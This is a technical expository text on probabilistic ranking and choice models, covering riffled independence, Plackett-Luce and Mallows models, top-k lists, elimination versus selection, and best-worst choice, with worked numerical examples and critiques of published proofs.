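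In the Plackett-Luce example, the probabilities of c's positions depend on the order of a and b. If a is above b, c is first, second or third with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If b is above a, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Item c is therefore not riffle independent of {a, b}.

Huang and Guestrin prove that A and B are riffle independent exactly when two conditions hold: the order within A is independent of the exact places of B's items, and the order within B is independent of the exact places of A's items. The condition on outsiders above, with A as S, gives only the first condition. If B has just one item, the second condition is trivial, so the buses in the last column of the table are riffle independent of the car.

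The second condition can fail for a Mallows block. With the reference ranking a, b, c, d, the order of b and c is independent of where a and d end up. But the odds of a ranking above d are 2 to 1 when b and c take the first two places and 32 to 1 when they take the middle two. Two groups can be riffle independent in a Mallows model only if both are blocks, so one must contain the top items of the reference ranking and the other the rest. This division does give riffled independence, because the probability of a ranking depends on how many pairs are reversed relative to the reference ranking, and the number of reversed pairs between the two groups depends only on how the groups are interleaved.

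One can therefore split off the top item of the reference ranking, then the next, and so on. Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2014), in *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings*, note that every Mallows model factors in this way. A Plackett-Luce model of three or more items with different weights has no riffle-independent division, because any division puts at least two items in one group, and riffled independence would require those items to have equal weights. So neither riffled independence nor IIA implies the other.

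Huang and Guestrin describe a test for riffled independence that takes three items at a time and checks whether the rank of an item in one group is independent of which of two items in the other group ranks higher. They compare this to Arrow's condition, under which a third item does not affect the preference between two others. The resemblance is limited, because in a Plackett-Luce model adding an item c leaves the probability that a ranks above b unchanged, but learning c's rank changes it.

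### Independent orders within separate nests

Ragain and Ugander end their proof by stating that nested IIA makes the orders within different nests independent. This is correct if each nest has the property on every choice set. With two nests, A and B, the probability of a ranking is the product of the probability of its order within A, the probability of its order within B, and the probabilities of the successive choices between the nests. To find the probability of a given pair of internal orders, we sum over all interleavings. At each step, the probabilities of taking the next item from A or from B add up to one, so the choices between nests also sum to one over all interleavings. This leaves the product of the probabilities of the two internal orders. The same argument works for more than two nests.

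Huang and Guestrin warn that independent internal orders are not enough for riffled independence, because the interleaving can still depend on them. In a Plackett-Luce model with two nests, the order within one nest is independent of the order within the other, but the interleaving depends on both orders because a nest whose strongest member is chosen early is less likely to supply the next item.

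Together, these results imply that, for repeated selection with positive probabilities, groups A and B are riffle independent if and only if both groups have nested IIA on every choice set and the chance that the next item comes from A depends only on how many items each group has left. This also follows from the product formula and is not a theorem from Huang and Guestrin's paper.

Rankings can be riffle independent without coming from repeated selection. Suppose two parties have two candidates each, and every voter ranks the four by alternating between parties, with half the voters starting with each party. If the order within each party is independent of the starting party, the parties are riffle independent. But after one candidate from each party has been ranked, the next comes from the party that went first. In repeated selection, the next choice can depend only on which candidates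 remain, and the same two can remain whichever party went first.

### An election with nearly independent groups

Huang and Guestrin looked for riffled independence in 5,738 complete ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election. Two of the five candidates, William Bevan and Charles Kiesler, were research psychologists. Max Siegle and Logan Wright were clinical psychologists, and Ira Iscoe was a community psychologist. The search method had no information about these affiliations. It first separated Iscoe from the other four, then divided those four into the researchers and the clinicians.

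They measured fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model matches the observed distribution and grows as the two differ more. Treating Iscoe as riffle independent of the other four gave a divergence of 0.0398, compared with 0.0841 when Kiesler, the winner, was treated that way. The full hierarchy had a divergence of 0.0676 with only 11 free parameters, while an unrestricted distribution over the 120 possible rankings has 119. Nearly all random samples of 1,000 ballots from the data produced the same hierarchy.

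The choices between the two main groups followed more than one pattern, and Huang and Guestrin fitted a mixture of two kinds of interleaving, one favouring each group. If riffled independence held exactly, ballots that put the researchers on top would still split between Bevan and Kiesler in the same proportions as those that put the clinicians on top.

The fit is only approximate, and the model gives Kiesler too few votes. Huang and colleagues suggest strategic voting as one possible reason, with voters ranking strong candidates from the opposing group lower than their true preferences. If clinicians' supporters ranked Kiesler below Bevan because Kiesler was the greater threat, the order of the two researchers would depend on which group a voter favoured, which would break riffled independence.

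## Which forms of independence survive in a top-k list?

When people build top-k lists by repeated selection from a logit, the odds that a rather than b is the first of the two to appear are the same for every list length and every set of other items. The odds of being on the list at all vary, as do the odds that a comes before b among lists that name both.

### How often each item makes the list

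Suppose the weights are again a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1, but people name only their top two. With three items, the top two determine the full ranking, so the probabilities come from the table of six rankings. The lists bc and cb leave out a and have a total probability of 0.10, so a is on the list with probability 0.90. The lists ac and ca leave out b and total 0.45, so b is on the list with probability 0.55. The ratio of a's probability to b's is 1.64 to 1, although a has three times the weight of b.

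If the choice set also contains an item d with weight 1, item a is on the top-2 list with probability 0.80 and item b with probability 0.40. The ratio of these probabilities rises to 2, even though the choices obey IIA.

An item can fill only one place in a top-k list. With three items, a takes first place with probability 0.60 and b with probability 0.20. But a takes second place less often than b, with probability 0.30 against 0.35, because a has usually already taken first. Adding a fourth item, d, makes a take first place less often, so a is more often still available for second.

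Survey statisticians meet the same fact in successive sampling, which draws items one at a time, without replacement, with probability proportional to weight. Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that light items have at least as much chance of inclusion per unit of weight as heavy ones, so the ratio of a heavier item's inclusion probability to a lighter item's never exceeds the ratio of their weights. Yu also divides the inclusion probabilities by k, so that they add up to one, and shows that they become more even as k grows. For the three items here, they go from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 when k = 1 to 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 when k = 2, and to one third each when k = 3.

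The sampling function in the statistical language R works this way. Lumley (2024) notes in *Another way to not sample without replacement* that many users wrongly expect an item's chance of inclusion to be proportional to its weight. In Lumley's simulation of 100,000 samples of three items from seven, an item with weight 3 was in 65,075 samples and each item with weight 1 was in about 28,000, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. In *Enhancing sample.int for unequal probability sampling*, Dicko and Lumley drew four items from twelve with weights 1 to 12. Proportional inclusion would have given the heaviest item a probability of 0.615 and the lightest 0.051, but the simulated frequencies were 0.561 and 0.059.

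Foster and Hart (2024) point out in *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* that no method can make inclusion proportional to weight if any item has more than 1/k of the total weight. For example, if item a has 60% of the weight among three items, a proportional method would have to put it on a top-2 list with probability 1.2.

A poll that reports how many respondents put each issue in their top three therefore understates the differences in weight between issues. The ratios between its counts also aren't directly comparable with those from a poll that offered more issues or asked for longer lists.

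### The order of two items when the list names both

With three items on offer, a comes first in 2/3 of the lists that name both a and b, as in the earlier table of places, although people choose a over b with probability 3/4. When d is on offer too, the list ab has probability 1/6 and ba has 1/10, so a comes first in only 5/8 of the lists that name both.

For top-2 lists under the Plackett-Luce model, there is a simple formula. If V is the total weight of everything on offer, then

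P(ab) / P(ba) = [V − v(b)] / [V − v(a)].

The ratio approaches one as the choice set grows. If the total weight is 100, *a* comes first in 50.5% of the lists that include both items.

Keeping only these lists favours those that start with b, because a is more likely to follow b than b is to follow a. The distortion disappears if the order of two items is independent of which two positions they occupy, as it is for items that are adjacent in the reference ranking of a Mallows model.

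### Which of two items appears first

Suppose instead that we keep every list that contains a or b, and record which of the two comes first. If a list contains only one of them, that one counts as first. With three items, we keep every top-2 list, and a counts as first in ab, ac and ca, which have a total probability of 0.75. When d is added, we drop the lists cd and dc. The remaining lists have a total probability of 0.933, and those in which a counts as first have a total probability of 0.70, so a's share is again 0.75.

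With four items, the odds of a against b for each list length are:

| Length of list | Being on the list | Coming first when the list names both | Being the first of the two to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | – | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 1.67 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.39 to 1 | 2.17 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The last column is constant because the first pick from the pair is a with probability 3/4 at whichever step it comes, as in the earlier proof of pairwise order independence. Adding over the first k steps gives

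P(a is the first of the two on the list) = 3/4 × P(the list names a or b).

The argument doesn't depend on what happens after the first of the two items appears. The other lists in the table don't give constant odds because they depend on whether the remaining item also makes the list.

The result extends to any subset S with nested IIA on every choice set. If all of S is on offer, then for every i in S,

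P(i is the first member of S on the list) = p(i,S) × P(the list names a member of S).

This follows by the same argument as for full rankings. In the earlier nested logit, for example, the blue bus is the first bus named in 3/4 of the lists that name a bus, whatever the list length.

Once some members of S have appeared in a list, the next member to appear, if there is one, follows the choice probabilities for the members that remain. With the four items a, b, c and d, let S be {a, b, c}. If b is first in a top-2 list and another member of S is second, that member is a rather than c with odds of 3 to 1, exactly as in a choice from {a, c}. An analyst can use these choices one at a time to fit a model for S without modelling the outside items. However, the probabilities for the first member change if we look only at top-2 lists that contain two members of S. In those lists, a comes first with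 probability 5/9, compared with 3/5 when people choose from S alone.

### Lists that name only one of the items

For data analysis, this means that lists with only one of two items are part of the evidence about their order. Suppose 1,000 people give top-2 lists of a, b and c in the proportions above:

| Lists | a first | b first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name both a and b | 300 | 150 | 2 to 1 |
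| Name only one of them | 450 | 100 | 4.5 to 1 |
| All | 750 | 250 | 3 to 1 |

An analyst who drops the 550 lists that name only one of the items will estimate odds of 2 to 1, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. To estimate the odds between those two items, the analyst can safely leave out lists that name neither. Fitting the full Plackett-Luce model by maximum likelihood treats both kinds of list correctly, as long as each choice set includes the items that were on offer but never named.

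When lists differ in length, the result can fail if the decision to stop depends on more than the names already listed. Suppose that, after naming c, people who would have named a next tend to stop, while those who would have named b carry on. Then b will appear too often in the lists relative to a. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (Awadelkarim and Ugander, 2024) deals with such differences by modelling list length separately and fitting different Plackett-Luce weights for different lengths. Since some lengths are rare, the method pulls the models for neighbouring lengths towards each other.

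### When the list has no order

Surveys often ask people to tick their top three issues without ranking them. Under repeated selection, the probability of an unordered set is the sum of the probabilities of its possible orders. If a, b and c have weights 3, 1 and 1, the sets {a, b} and {a, c} each have probability 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, and {b, c} has probability 0.10.

The odds between sets also depend on what else is on offer. The odds of {a, c} against {b, c}, which differ only in replacing a with b, are 4.5 to 1 without d and 4 to 1 with it. Under rejective sampling, which draws k items independently and starts again if any item comes up twice, these odds are always 3 to 1, because the probability of a set is proportional to the product of its items' weights. Inclusion probabilities are still not proportional to weight. Yu proves that they are even more uniform than in successive sampling,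 and with the three items here they are 0.857 for a and 0.571 for b.

Without the order, an analyst can't tell which item came first in the set {a, b}. Counting every item in the set as the winner of a separate contest against every item outside it can give the wrong odds. In the example, the set includes a but not b with probability 0.45, and b but not a with probability 0.10, so the estimated odds are 4.5 to 1 in favor of a. For ordered top-k lists, counting which item of each pair appears first gives the right odds.

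Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that this treatment of partial rankings can leave an error that no amount of data removes. In *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), they instead compare whole groups of items, and limit the size of the preferred group to keep the calculation manageable. Their estimates approach the true values as the data grow. Allowing larger groups reduces the error but takes more computation.

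### Two formulas for the same probability

Dutch researchers proposed the multichoice logit for unordered sets in 1999, in a study of preferences among classical concerts. Its formula looks quite different from a sum over orders. Let A be the chosen set, R the set of items left out, and v(R) the total weight of R. Then

P(A) = 1 − (sum of v(R) / [v(R) + v(i)] over all i in A) + (sum of v(R) / [v(R) + v(i) + v(j)] over all pairs i, j in A) − …

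and so on, with alternating signs, up to the whole of A. Each fraction is the probability that some item left out beats all the chosen items named in the denominator. The set A takes the top places when no item left out beats any member of A, and the alternating signs correct for counting the same failure more than once. For the set {a, b} the formula gives

1 − 1/4 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.45,

which matches the sum over the two orders.

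Albagli (2026), in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, proves that the two formulas always agree for the logit. When the chosen items are i and j, and V is again the total weight, the order ij has probability

v(i)/V × v(j)/[v(R) + v(j)] = v(i)/V × (1 − v(R)/[v(R) + v(j)]).

Since V = v(i) + v(j) + v(R), this equals

v(i)/V − v(R)/[v(R) + v(j)] + v(R)/V.

The multichoice formula follows from adding the same expression with i and j exchanged and using v(i)/V + v(j)/V = 1 − v(R)/V. For larger sets, Albagli separates the first pick, applies the result to the remaining chosen items and collects the terms.

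Allison and Christakis also summed over orders in 1994 to handle ties in the rank-ordered logit. A researcher can therefore code the chosen items as tied for first place and the rest as tied for second, and use existing software for rankings with ties. The tie among the items left out does not affect the estimates, because the probabilities of all their possible orders add up to one. A tie here means only that the survey did not ask for the items' order, not that people are indifferent between them.

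In the example, a researcher who knows that b and c have equal weights can recover the weight of a from the sets alone. If b and c have weight 1 and a has weight v, the set {b, c} has probability 2/[(v + 2)(v + 1)]. Setting this equal to the observed share of 0.10 gives v = 3.

The number of terms in the multichoice formula grows quickly with the number of chosen items. Ten chosen items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, while the formula has 1,024 terms, an initial one plus one for each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets. Albagli notes that the calculation may become impractical for large problems and points to an iterative method that Roussille and Scuderi developed for the same likelihood.

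### Mallows-type models for displayed subsets

A shop or website may show different people different subsets of its products and ask each person for their top k. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) proposes a model for such data. Like the Mallows model, it multiplies a ranking's probability by a number q between zero and one for each unit of distance from a reference ranking, but only adjacent items count towards the distance. With n items, a pair in places i and i + 1 that is in the wrong order relative to the reference ranking adds n − i to the distance, so errors near the top count for more.

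Choices from a displayed set then follow the Mallows choice rule described earlier, with each step down the reference ranking multiplying the weight by q. Repeated selection by that rule gives the classic Mallows model, but Feng and Tang's model gives different rankings. With three items, the two models differ only in that the probabilities of bac and bca are swapped. In Feng and Tang's model with q = 1/2, a person who puts b first puts c second with probability 2/3, but a person who sees only a and c chooses a with probability 2/3, so no single choice rule for {a, c} can produce both results.

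With four items, Feng and Tang's model gives rankings that no choice model can produce by repeated selection, even if everyone sees the same set. In their model, the next item depends on the last one named, as if the reference ranking restarted just after that item and wrapped around at the end. After a and then c, d is twice as likely as b to come next, but after c and then a, b is twice as likely as d. The same two items remain in both cases, so repeated selection from a choice model would give them the same odds.

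Some independence survives in a top-k list. The probability of a list from a displayed set depends only on the members of that set, so the order of any two items does not depend on what else people see. For neighbours in the reference ranking, the odds of which comes first on a list also stay constant, because restarting the reference ranking after an outside item never separates them. But with three items, the odds that a comes before b are 4 to 1 in top-2 lists that include both, compared with 2 to 1 when people see only those two.

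Feng and Tang tested the model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and estimated the same reference ranking from top-1, top-2 and top-3 lists. They caution that a single version of the model suits populations with a rough consensus, and use a mixture of several versions when tastes differ.

*Generalized Top-k Mallows Model for Ranked Choices* (Haddadan and Ahmadian, 2025) models people who rank k items and are indifferent among the rest. A person's list is less probable the more pairs it reverses relative to a reference top-k list, and the more pairs that only one of the two lists orders. The penalty for a pair can depend on the items in it. When a shop displays some products, the customer can choose one of them or buy nothing. The customer takes whichever of these options is highest on their list, or picks at random if none is on it.

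For a fixed list length, repeated selection can produce these lists. Haddadan and Ahmadian do not state this, but it follows from their formula. Each pick adds a penalty for the items on the reference list that it passes over, and this penalty depends only on the pick and the items that remain. The other penalties depend only on which items are left off at the end. Let f(i,T) be the factor by which picking i from T multiplies the probability of a list, and let h(T) be the combined weight of all ways to complete the list from T, including the final penalties. The required choice rule is

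p(i,T) = f(i,T) × h(T − {i}) / h(T).

The choice rule changes with k. Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and the reference list is (a) when k = 1 and (a, b) when k = 2. When k = 1, b and c are equally likely to take first place, because neither is on the reference list. When k = 2, if each reversed pair halves a list's probability, b is twice as likely as c to take first place. So a single choice model can't cover lists of every length here, although it can in ordinary repeated selection.

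This choice rule also doesn't give the model's predictions for displayed subsets. Suppose the options are a, b and buying nothing, in that reference order, with k = 2 and the same penalty for reversed pairs. If the shop displays only a, the customer buys it with probability 16/21, or about 0.76. If a list starts with b, the remaining options are also a and buying nothing, but a comes next with probability 2/3.

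Haddadan and Ahmadian fitted their model to 5,000 top-10 lists from a menu of 100 kinds of sushi, and it predicted choices from random displays more accurately than a logit model did. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because they used error on the test data to select two of its parameters.

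## Does it matter whether the ranking is built from the top or from the bottom?

It matters when the choices have to obey IIA. Repeated selection and repeated elimination can produce the same distributions over rankings of a fixed set of items. But when one uses a choice model with IIA, the other usually needs a model without it to match it.

Repeated elimination builds a ranking from the bottom. Someone decides which item goes last, removes it, decides which of the rest goes next to last, and continues until one item is left at the top. Let e(i,T) be the probability that i goes last when the items in T remain. The ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ then has probability

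e(xₙ, U) × e(xₙ₋₁, U − {xₙ}) × … × e(x₂, {x₁, x₂}).

Mathematically, e is an ordinary choice model, except that a high probability now means an item is unattractive. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) calls a model of this kind, which begins by eliminating the least relevant object in a list, reverse Plackett-Luce.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose someone ranks three tones by loudness. The instruction could be to start with the loudest or with the softest, and one would expect the same results either way. Yellott describes a theorem of Block and Marschak (1960), extending earlier results of Luce, that makes this expectation hard to keep. The three-item version has three assumptions:

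- Choices and rankings come from the same random scores. The probability of choosing an item from a set is then the probability that it ranks ahead of the other members, even when the person ranks further items too. This applies both to choosing the best and to choosing the worst.
- People rank by independent choices, using repeated selection from the top and repeated elimination from the bottom.
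- Rankings are reversible, so a given order of the items has the same probability in both directions.

Together, these assumptions imply complete indifference, meaning that every item is equally likely to be chosen from any set and all six rankings have probability 1/6. The theorem requires positive choice probabilities, since a listener who never makes a mistake satisfies all three assumptions without being indifferent.

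The proof starts from the earlier result that repeated selection with pairwise order independence implies the choice axiom. The first two assumptions supply both properties, so choices of the best item follow a logit with some weights v. By the same argument, choices of the worst item follow a logit with weights v*.

It remains to compare the two sets of weights. For a pair, reversibility means that people choose i as the better item exactly as often as they choose j as the worse one. The weights v* must therefore be 1/v, up to a common factor. For the ranking ijk, reversibility then requires

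v(i)/[v(i) + v(j) + v(k)] × v(j)/[v(j) + v(k)] = (1/v(k))/[1/v(i) + 1/v(j) + 1/v(k)] × (1/v(j))/[1/v(i) + 1/v(j)].

This simplifies to v(j)² = v(i) × v(k). Any of the items can be in the middle, so the square of each weight equals the product of the other two. The cube of each weight is then the product of all three, so the weights are equal.

In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, De Palma and Kilani (2023) prove a similar theorem without assuming independent choices. They assume instead that one distribution over rankings underlies all choices, and that best and worst choices both follow a logit. Again, only complete indifference is possible. The advance is limited because Yellott had already noted that, for three items with common random scores, independent choices and the choice axiom are equivalent. Any larger set contains sets of three,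 to which the older theorem applies.

### How large the difference is

With weights 3, 1 and 1 from the top, the matching weights from the bottom are 1/3, 1 and 1. The two logits give these ranking probabilities:

| Rankings | From the top | From the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| abc and acb, each | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| bac and cab, each | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| bca and cba, each | 0.050 | 0.071 |

The largest difference is 0.043. A computer search by Yellott found that, for three items, the difference is never more than 0.05, which Yellott considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. Whether it can be detected depends on the amount of data. With 100 rankings in each direction, the standard error of the difference for bac is about 0.047, which is larger than the difference. With 5,000 in each direction, the standard error is about 0.007, and the difference would be easy to detect.

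Yellott explains both the theorem and the small discrepancy by the shape of the random noise. When the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the choice axiom requires the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential. Ranking from the bottom reverses the sign of every score, which turns the long right tail into a long left tail. The reversed distribution isn't Gumbel, so the choices of the worst item can't follow a logit. But the Gumbel distribution is only mildly lopsided, so reversing it changes the probabilities little.

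Symmetric noise, such as the normal distribution, gives reversible rankings for any number of items. However, these rankings violate the second assumption, because they do not come from independent choices with the same probabilities as separate choices. Some asymmetric distributions also give reversible rankings, but only up to a certain number of items. Yellott constructs one that is reversible for three items but not for four. None of the familiar asymmetric distributions is an exception of this kind.

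### The elimination form of a repeated-selection model

Despite the theorem, an analyst can still describe top-down rankings as if people had built them from the bottom. In repeated selection, the set of items already placed grows as a Markov chain, as Csiszár shows, and it remains a Markov chain when run backwards. The ranking can therefore be described as repeated elimination, in which the chance that an item takes the lowest open place depends only on which items remain.

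The elimination probabilities have an explicit formula. Let H(T) be the probability that the members of T take the top places in the full ranking, in any order. Then

e(i,T) = H(T − {i}) × p(i, U − (T − {i})) / H(T).

The numerator is the probability that the other members of T come first and i comes next. Dividing by H(T) gives the probability that i is the lowest member of T, given that the members of T take the top places. The same argument turns any repeated-elimination model into a repeated-selection model.

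For the Plackett-Luce table with weights 3, 1 and 1, the elimination probabilities are:

| Items remaining | a goes last | b goes last | c goes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| a, b | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| a, c | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| b, c | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These last-place probabilities give every ranking its original probability. For example, the ranking bac has probability 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.15, because c is placed last with probability 0.45 and a is then placed below b with probability 1/3. But the last-place probabilities violate IIA, since the odds that b rather than a is placed last are 2 to 1 when only those two remain and 4.5 to 1 when c is also available.

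The elimination model breaks the impossibility theorem's first assumption, so this does not contradict the theorem. In the full ranking, b is below a with probability 0.75, but the model puts b last in the pair {a, b} with probability only 2/3. The 2/3 is the probability that b is below a given that c is last, and c is more likely to be last when b ranks well.

For the same reason, the elimination probabilities depend on the set that people started with. If there is a fourth item, d, with weight 1, and c and d have already been placed last, the odds that b is placed below a are 5 to 3 instead of 2 to 1. A single logit model can describe top-down rankings of both the three items and the four, but no single elimination model can describe both, so the two descriptions are interchangeable only when everyone ranks the same set.

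### A mistaken proposition

Ragain and Ugander call a family of choice models reversible if repeated selection from any member gives the same rankings as repeated elimination from some member. Their Proposition B.2 states that, for four or more items, no family that includes every logit is reversible. The family of all choice models is a counterexample, because it includes every logit and is reversible by the Markov chain argument.

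Their proof claims that no choice model can produce certain Plackett-Luce rankings by repeated elimination. If c and d take the last two places, elimination requires the order of a and b to be independent of the order of c and d. In a Plackett-Luce model, the probability that a is first and b second, given the order of the last two, is

[v(a) + v(c) + v(d)] / [v(a) + v(b) + 2v(c) + 2v(d)],

whichever of c and d is last. The condition therefore holds. The printed proof instead compares the probabilities of the full rankings abcd and abdc, which differ whenever c and d have different weights. It mistakes these joint probabilities for conditional ones.

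Ragain and Ugander correctly conclude from the proposition that the context-dependent model is not reversible for four or more items, but this conclusion needs a different proof. Suppose items a, b, c and d have weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. In the elimination form, the odds that b rather than a goes last are 5 to 3 when only those two remain and 8 to 3 when c or d also remains, so adding c or d multiplies the odds by 1.6. In a context-dependent model, adding both would multiply the odds by 1.6 twice, giving about 4.3 to 1, but the actual odds among all four are 19 to 3, or about 6.3 to 1. With more than four items, the same mismatch appears if the additional ones have very small weights. Their similar claim about pairwise choice Markov chains still needs a proof.

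An analyst who restricts the choice model therefore has to know whether the rankings list items from best to worst or from worst to best. The sushi rankings that many researchers use were originally described in reverse order, and Ragain and Ugander warn that fitting a logit to reversed rankings means fitting a different family of models.

### What survives reversal

Reversing the rankings from a Mallows model gives another Mallows model with the same θ and the reverse reference ranking. Suppose the reference ranking is a, b, c and each step along it halves an item's weight. From the bottom, c, b and a go last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The ranking bac then has probability 4/7 × 1/3 = 4/21, the same as the top-down product 2/7 × 2/3. In both procedures, each pair that disagrees with the reference lowers a ranking's probability by the same factor, and the number of such pairs is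 the same from either end.

Nested IIA can fail when a ranking built from the top is read from the bottom. In the earlier nested logit with a car, a blue bus of weight 3 and a red bus of weight 1, the odds of choosing the blue bus over the red one are 3 to 1 with or without the car. From the bottom, the odds that the red bus rather than the blue one comes last are 3.46 to 1 among all three vehicles, but 2.37 to 1 once the car has been placed last and only the buses remain. If the bus nest's value depends only on how many buses are available, the odds are 3 to 1 in both directions, with or without the car.

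For a pair among three items with positive probabilities, nested IIA holds both from the top and from the bottom only if the pair's order is independent of the places it takes. Take the odds that the blue bus ranks above the red one, given the two places they occupy. Under nested IIA from the top, the odds for second and third place are a weighted average of the other two odds. Under nested IIA from the bottom, the same is true of the odds for first and second place. If the three odds were not all equal, neither of these averages could be the highest or the lowest, so the odds for first and third place would have to be both, which is impossible.

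### Elimination for top-k lists

For lists that stop after k items, Ragain and Ugander define repeated elimination using only the listed items. The probability of a list is proportional to the product of the chances of each elimination. For the list ab, this product is the chance that b is eliminated first from {a, b}. Ragain and Ugander prove that, for any choice model, the products for all lists of k items add up to the number of different sets of k items, so dividing by that number gives probabilities that add up to 1.

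A shorter proof shows that, oddly, every set of k items is equally likely after the division, so the choice model determines only the order within the list. For any fixed set of k items, the products are the probabilities of its full rankings, which add up to one. Every set therefore has the same total before the division.

With the elimination probabilities in the table above, this version gives {b, c} probability 1/3 as the top two, although a misses the top two in only 10% of the original rankings. The two figures differ because the definition leaves out the choices that eliminated everything below place k. Including them would require adding up the probabilities of all the full rankings that begin with the list. The constant divisor makes the model easy to fit, but the fitted model cannot explain why some items appear on more lists than others.

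### Choosing the best and the worst

Some surveys ask people to name both the best and the worst item in a set. In *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, Colonius (2020) traces the theory to Marley's 1968 work on rankings built from a mixture of best and worst choices, and the survey task to Finn and Louviere in 1992. One answer about four items reveals the person's favourite in 9 of the 11 subsets with at least two items, leaving only the order of the two middle items unknown.

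According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for such data uses the MaxDiff model, which multiplies the logit probability that an item is the best by the reversed-logit probability that another is the worst of the rest. With three items, this gives the same ranking probabilities as the Plackett-Luce model, because the worst is chosen from only two items. With four items, the models can differ. Suppose items a, b, c and d have weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. If b is the best, the probability that a is the worst is 1/7 under MaxDiff and 1/10 under Plackett-Luce.

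MaxDiff can also be incompatible with any distribution over rankings. De Palma and Kilani prove that, if such a distribution exists, the best-choice probabilities determine the worst-choice ones. For three items,

P(a is worst) = 1 − P(a beats b) − P(a beats c) + P(a is best),

and larger sets have a longer formula with alternating signs. In the example with four items, MaxDiff's best choices follow a logit, so the formula gives a a probability of 0.05 of being worst. MaxDiff gives 0.071. De Palma and Kilani propose keeping the logit for the best item and using their formula for the worst of the rest. This agrees with Plackett-Luce rankings, but they have not yet compared its predictions with MaxDiff's on survey data.

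Colonius claimed in 2020 that a set of inequalities was necessary and sufficient for best-worst probabilities to come from random scores. The simplest inequality says that adding an item can't raise the probability that a is best and b worst. Doignon showed in 2023 that the inequalities are not sufficient for four or more items.

In *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*, Colonius (2024) acknowledges Doignon's result and constructs ranking probabilities for four items. But the construction starts from one pair of items, and different pairs can give different probabilities. If everyone's ranking is abcd, starting from a and b gives that ranking a probability of 1/6, while starting from a and d gives it 1/2. The construction therefore does not give a single distribution that accounts for all the choices.

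Even complete best-worst data do not always determine the rankings. Mallahi-Karai and Salamat (2026), in *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope*, prove that the best-worst probabilities from all subsets of n items contain

n(n − 3) × 2ⁿ⁻² + n(n − 1)/2 − n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + n

independent numbers if they come from a distribution over rankings. For ten items this is 17,855, compared with 4,097 for best choices alone and 3,628,799 for the full distribution. For four items it is 22, one short of the 23 needed. The earlier example in which only the twelve rankings an even number of swaps from abcd can occur, each with probability 1/12, shows what the missing number can hide. For any best and worst item, exactly one order of the middle two is possible, so all the best-worst probabilities are the same as if all 24 rankings were equally likely.

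## Is repeated choice the same as sorting items by random utility?

Repeated choice is not, in general, the same as sorting items by random utility. Sorting means drawing the scores once and ranking the items from highest to lowest. Repeated choice means keeping only the winner of each draw and drawing new scores for the remaining items. Both methods give an item the same chance of coming first. For the logit, the probabilities for the lower places are also the same. If a random utility model violates IIA, the two methods give different ranking probabilities for at least some sets of items.

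Marden illustrates the difference with five items that end up in the order B, C, D, A, E. Under sorting, a single set of scores has to fall in that order. Under repeated selection, the first draw might put B first and C last. Only the top item in each draw counts, so C can still take second place by coming first in the next draw.

### Why the logit gives the same answer

Suppose the items are runners whose finishing times are independent and exponentially distributed, with rate v(i) for item i. The chance that i finishes first is v(i) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit formula. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that minus the logarithm of an exponential variable has a Gumbel distribution. Since the logit's scores include Gumbel noise, sorting them from highest to lowest is the same as listing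 the runners in order of arrival.

Exponential waiting times have no memory. If runner i has not finished by time t, the chance of waiting at least s longer is

exp(−v(i)(t + s)) / exp(−v(i)t) = exp(−v(i)s),

the same as at the start. Once the first runner has finished, the others might as well begin a new race, so drawing new times changes nothing. With weights a = 3, b = 1 and c = 1, for example, a beats c with probability 3/4 after b has won, just as in a separate choice. Both methods give the Plackett-Luce model.

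Marden is inclined to see the agreement as "a bit of a fluke". Yellott gives another reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a café offers k identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk, and every cup has an independent score. If the noise has the same distribution for every cup, only Gumbel noise guarantees that the probability of choosing coffee doesn't depend on k. But independent scores for identical cups are hard to defend, for the same reason as in Debreu's bus example.

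### Agreement and the choice axiom

Sorting always has pairwise order independence, because x ranks above y exactly when x has the higher score, whatever else is on the list. If sorting and repeated selection agree for every set of items, then repeated selection also has pairwise order independence, so its choices must satisfy Luce's choice axiom, as shown earlier.

For three items the converse also holds, and Yellott gives a formula that proves it. Item j beats k in two cases: j comes first of all three, or i comes first and j second. Under sorting, therefore,

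P(ijk) = p(j,{j,k}) − p(j,{i,j,k}).

If the choices follow a logit with weights v and total weight V, the right side is

v(j)/[v(j) + v(k)] − v(j)/V = v(i)/V × v(j)/[v(j) + v(k)],

which is the Plackett-Luce probability. So for three items with positive choice probabilities, sorting agrees with repeated selection exactly when the choices obey IIA.

With four items, IIA no longer guarantees that sorting by random utility and repeated choice give the same ranking probabilities. The earlier example with twelve equally likely rankings satisfies IIA and can come from sorting, but not from repeated choice.

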